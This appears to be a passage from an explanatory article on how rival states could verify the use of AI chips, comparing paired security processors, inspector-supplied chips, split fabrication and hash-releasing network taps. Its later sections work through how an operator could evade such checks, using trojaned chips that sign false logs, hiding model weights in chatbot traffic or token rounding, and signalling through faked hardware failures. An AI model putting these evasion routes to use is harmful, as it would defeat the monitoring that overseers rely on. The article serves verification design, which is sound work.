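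Even a perfect security block would depend on other chips. A signal processor at the end of an optical cable turns light into bits before the data reaches the block, and a trojan in that processor could alter the data. Cankaya writes that making such processors trustworthy for even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Nuclear arms control has had the same difficulty with all but the simplest electronics.

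Another reason to rely less on the chip is that new AI chips take years to develop, whereas Cankaya wants a system that could go into existing data centres within weeks or months. China's existing AI chips will never have a jointly reviewed security block. Replacing chips after someone finds a flaw would also be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Such flaws are common even when the maker is honest. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations.

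### The reply: cheating can be too risky without proof

Aarne and Petrie argue that even an imperfect version of their production checks would probably make the factory a harder target than other parts of the system, so an attacker would attack those parts instead. They don't claim that inspections can prove a chip is clean. Ilhan and colleagues also favour several layers of protection.

Cankaya accepts the same deterrence logic for the system proposed in the draft. If a violator would lose 20 times as much by being caught as it could gain from the violation, a detection chance of just over 5 per cent is enough to deter it. By that standard, chip inspections don't have to prove that anything is absent either.

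The two sides differ more on how well a cheater can predict the outcome. A state that has found a trojan the inspectors' microscopes always miss will think its chance of being caught is near zero. It can also rehearse against monitoring devices outside the chip, but it did not make those devices and would have to make them produce convincing false records. This favours Cankaya's view wherever the evidence comes from the chip alone. Inspections still add some risk for the cheater, because rehearsals can't rule out a whistleblower or an unexpected test.

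### Paired security processors

Aarne and Petrie suggest a design for rival blocs that can't agree on one security processor. Each bloc makes its own processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. They leave the technical details open, but a log entry might go through these steps:

1. The AI chip reports a finished piece of work, and the same report goes to both processors.
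2. Each processor works out the log entry independently.
3. A comparator checks that the two entries are identical.
4. If they match, both processors sign the entry and the AI chip continues. If they differ, the device locks.

If a trojan in the Chinese processor left out some operations, its entry would not match the American processor's. Third countries could also trust the pair, as long as the two blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could remain viable if the cost of security rose from, say, 5 to 10 per cent.

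The comparator can be simple enough to build from separate parts that both sides can examine, since comparing two 256-bit values takes 256 gates to check the bits and 255 more to combine the results. But a single extra wire could bypass it, so Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure that both sides trust, or with several nested enclosures from different blocs.

Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already compare the outputs of redundant computers, but Cankaya notes that they usually do this to survive faults rather than attacks. One research design, SAFER PATH, addressed suspected trojans. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it did not show how well processors from different makers would work together.

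Pairing protects the log against a security block that falsifies it, but a major weakness is that both processors get their information from the accelerator. If an Ascend chip reported only half of its operations, both processors would record the same false number. Making every command pass through both processors would help, though inspectors would still have to search the accelerator for another route to its arithmetic units.

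The inspected state might refuse because the rival's processor could shut down its chips by returning a wrong answer. Chips would also be locked by accident. If each pair disagreed by mistake once in ten years, 1.5 million chips would produce about 400 lockouts a day. It would be safer to record the disagreement and let the chip continue, but then the pair could no longer enforce a limit automatically.

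### A security chip from the inspecting state

A simpler arrangement uses only the inspecting state's processor. IFP, a US think tank, describes adding a "guarantee processor" to an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it could verify claims about the chip's use and, if the parties wished, enforce rules. For an Ascend chip, Huawei would supply the accelerator and the inspecting state the processor:

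1. The inspecting state makes the processor and loads its secret key.
2. Staff from both sides install it on the accelerator's links to the rest of the system and seal the enclosure.
3. The processor records the programs and data that cross those links, and signs the record.
4. Inspectors collect the records and occasionally examine the enclosure for tampering.

Huawei's factory would never handle the key, so it could not keep a copy. The inspecting state would also know that its own processor recorded and signed the data correctly.

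How much the processor could record depends on where it sits. Baker and colleagues explain that an AI chip's links to its memory and neighbouring chips reveal the most, but they carry terabytes a second. The memory also shares a package with the chip, so Huawei would have to redesign the package to tap the memory link. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to tap, but less of the chip's activity crosses them.

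Neither position shows what the arithmetic cores do with data already inside the chip. A trojan could also make an ordinary command behave differently from its documentation. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for this by re-running a random sample of the chip's low-level programs on secured chips. The check would reveal the hidden behavior only if the sample included a program that triggered it.

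Aarne and Petrie think this arrangement is probably infeasible for the processor itself, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. The processor would also sit close to the inspected state's AI models. After the dispute over Nvidia's H20, Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American processor beside every accelerator. Aarne and Petrie think it is more promising for each bloc to make the protective enclosures for the other's chips.

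Baker and colleagues describe a way to use licences without letting the inspecting state switch the chips off. A small, known group of the inspected state's own chips would approve every licence. The inspecting state would monitor all communication with that group, so it would learn about each approval, but it could not block any. The inspected state could keep spare approving chips in secure storage in case someone sabotaged the first group.

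### Splitting the work between suppliers

Defence researchers have also studied split fabrication as a way to limit what one supplier can do. One factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the upper layers. The first factory never receives the complete circuit, so it has more trouble working out where a trojan would be useful. NDIA, a US defence-industry association, assessed which new methods could make commercial factories trustworthy enough for sensitive military chips, and recommended a new review process for approving their use.

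The secrecy would not work against Huawei, which designed the circuit. If the inspecting state's factory added the upper wiring, inspectors would know that those layers matched the approved layout, but the transistors would still come from SMIC. The two factories would also have to align wires spaced a few tens of nanometres apart, and China would depend on its rival to finish every chip.

Splitting the functions is more practical. SMIC could make the accelerator while other suppliers made the chips that hold the keys and sign the logs. *A Touch of Evil*, a 2017 paper, addresses the general problem of building secure cryptographic hardware from untrusted components. If each log needed signatures from chips made by two independent suppliers, neither supplier could forge a log alone. But the accelerator could still send false information to both chips.

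### Network taps that release only hashes

Cankaya's preferred alternative leaves the AI chips as they are and monitors the cables. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would handle all traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's label that the sender could choose freely. Where it needs random numbers, both states generate them together. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries little hidden information.
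2. A processor that the inspecting state trusts calculates a hash for each group of packets.
3. Equipment controlled by the inspected state retransmits the hashes on a fixed schedule, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light signal.
4. The hashes go to the inspecting state through an optical fibre. Passive splitters, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together, give both sides copies so that each can check the other's equipment.
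5. The inspected state recalculates every hash from its own record of the traffic. If the tap had sent part of a secret AI model instead of a hash, the values would differ.

Neither state has to trust the other's processors. Both have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but these contain no digital logic and are much easier to inspect than a chip. The tap can also be simple. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes that the tap only collect evidence and that separate computers do the complicated analysis.

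For an audit, the inspecting state chooses some hashes at random. The inspected state then loads the matching traffic into an isolated computer system inside its own data centre. Cankaya recommends that this system contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the inspecting state, one by the inspected state and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against its hash, repeats the declared computation and determines whether that computation followed the rules. A minimal result leaves the isolated system only if the clusters agree. With 3,000 random checks, auditors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that affected one record in 1,000.

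Auditors might want to repeat the work on Ascend chips, which the inspecting state doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes giving the untrusted chip only the inputs. A small trusted computer keeps the declared answer and compares it with the chip's result, so a trojan can't simply copy the answer. The inspected state could still try to hide the answer in the inputs. Software that imitates the chip would avoid the problem, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

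### What can still get past the taps

A tap at the edge of a data centre doesn't record the traffic between the chips inside. This matters most for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Inspectors would have to draw the monitored boundary around the whole training cluster, or tap the much busier internal links as well.

AI outputs can also carry hidden information. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so a repeated computation may not give exactly the same answer. If auditors tolerate small differences, a cheater can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits in each token, the short piece of text a language model produces at each step. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak 40 megabits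 a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a related proposal, uses the same principle to set a limit on leaks. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less room remains for a hidden message. If the repeated computation gives the actual token a probability *p*, the unexplained information is:

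*−log₂ p*

A probability of 93 per cent leaves about 0.1 bits, and a perfect prediction leaves none. Cankaya believes that auditors can reproduce results exactly if operators record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has already done some of the necessary work by publishing software that gives repeatable results, apparently with little loss of speed.

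The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built a device that cleans traffic in a similar way at full speed, but it uses a programmable switch that neither state could trust without checking it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the gateway in a few months.

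The inspected state would have several reasons to refuse. A single link running at full speed carries about a petabyte a day, and the state would have to store that traffic or be able to reproduce it. The audit room would contain a rival's computers processing the inspected state's AI models and its customers' data, where a leak of even a few bits could matter. Inspectors would also need guards, cameras and radio sensors around the data centre, because a hidden transmitter or a signal in the power line would bypass the taps. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them.

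None of the three arrangements replaces every governance feature:

| Governance feature | Paired processors | Inspecting state's processor | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes, for software that both processors measure | Yes, for software loaded through it | Partly, since repeating a computation tests which model produced the output |
| Workload logging | Yes, if the accelerator reports its work truthfully | Yes, for work that crosses the monitored links | Yes for answering users, but weak for training inside the boundary |
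| Usage limits | Yes, but either side could stop the chip | Yes, but the rival could stop the chip | Only limits on traffic, if the gateway enforces them |
| Location reports | Yes, if the processors stay attached to the accelerator | Yes, on the same condition | No, inspectors must count the chips behind the tap |

### One undeclared training run

The earlier example, in which 10,000 altered chips train a secret model for 90 days, shows what taps would add. The operator declares that the chips are running a chatbot, and a trojan in each chip makes its security block sign false logs.

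If inspectors rely only on on-chip features, the operator can load the training data and send the trigger. For 90 days, the chips record chatbot work that never happened, and every signature is valid. The operator then copies the finished one-terabyte model to another site. Inspectors may have sampled an altered chip earlier, but if their laboratory couldn't detect the alteration, they couldn't discover the training run from the logs.

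Even with taps, the operator might get the training data in by disguising it as files uploaded by chatbot users, because Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on information hidden in inputs.

The training itself would be harder to explain. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and about 200 bytes of traffic per token, 10,000 busy chips should send out four gigabytes a second, but the taps would record almost nothing during training. If the operator filled the gap with answers from a smaller model, auditors who reran a sample on the declared model would get different results. The operator could instead claim that the chips were idle. Baker and colleagues propose separate power meters, which would show that claim to be false because training uses much more electricity than idling.

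The operator would then have to get the model out. Suppose it waits until training ends, restarts the chatbot and mixes the model's data into the real answers. A full day of chatbot traffic is about 350 terabytes, so the model would make up roughly 0.3 per cent of it. About 1,000 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching some of the model's data. Spreading the transfer over more days wouldn't help if auditors made 1,000 checks every day.

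Hiding the model in small differences between tokens would be safer but slower. At 0.1 bits per token, the transfer would take 46 days with every chip serving users. If more exact audits cut the leak to 0.001 bits per token, the transfer would take more than 12 years.

The operator might not need to move the model, because it could run the model inside the data centre and send out only short answers, for example by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 10,000 chips could send about 60 bits a day this way, or roughly eight letters. That would be too slow for copying a model but enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

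Inspectors could wipe the chips' memory between declared jobs by filling it with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back to confirm that no space remained for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group of servers' working memory and hours for their storage drives. The operator could still save the model on an extra drive beforehand, so inspectors would also have to search the building and watch its exits.
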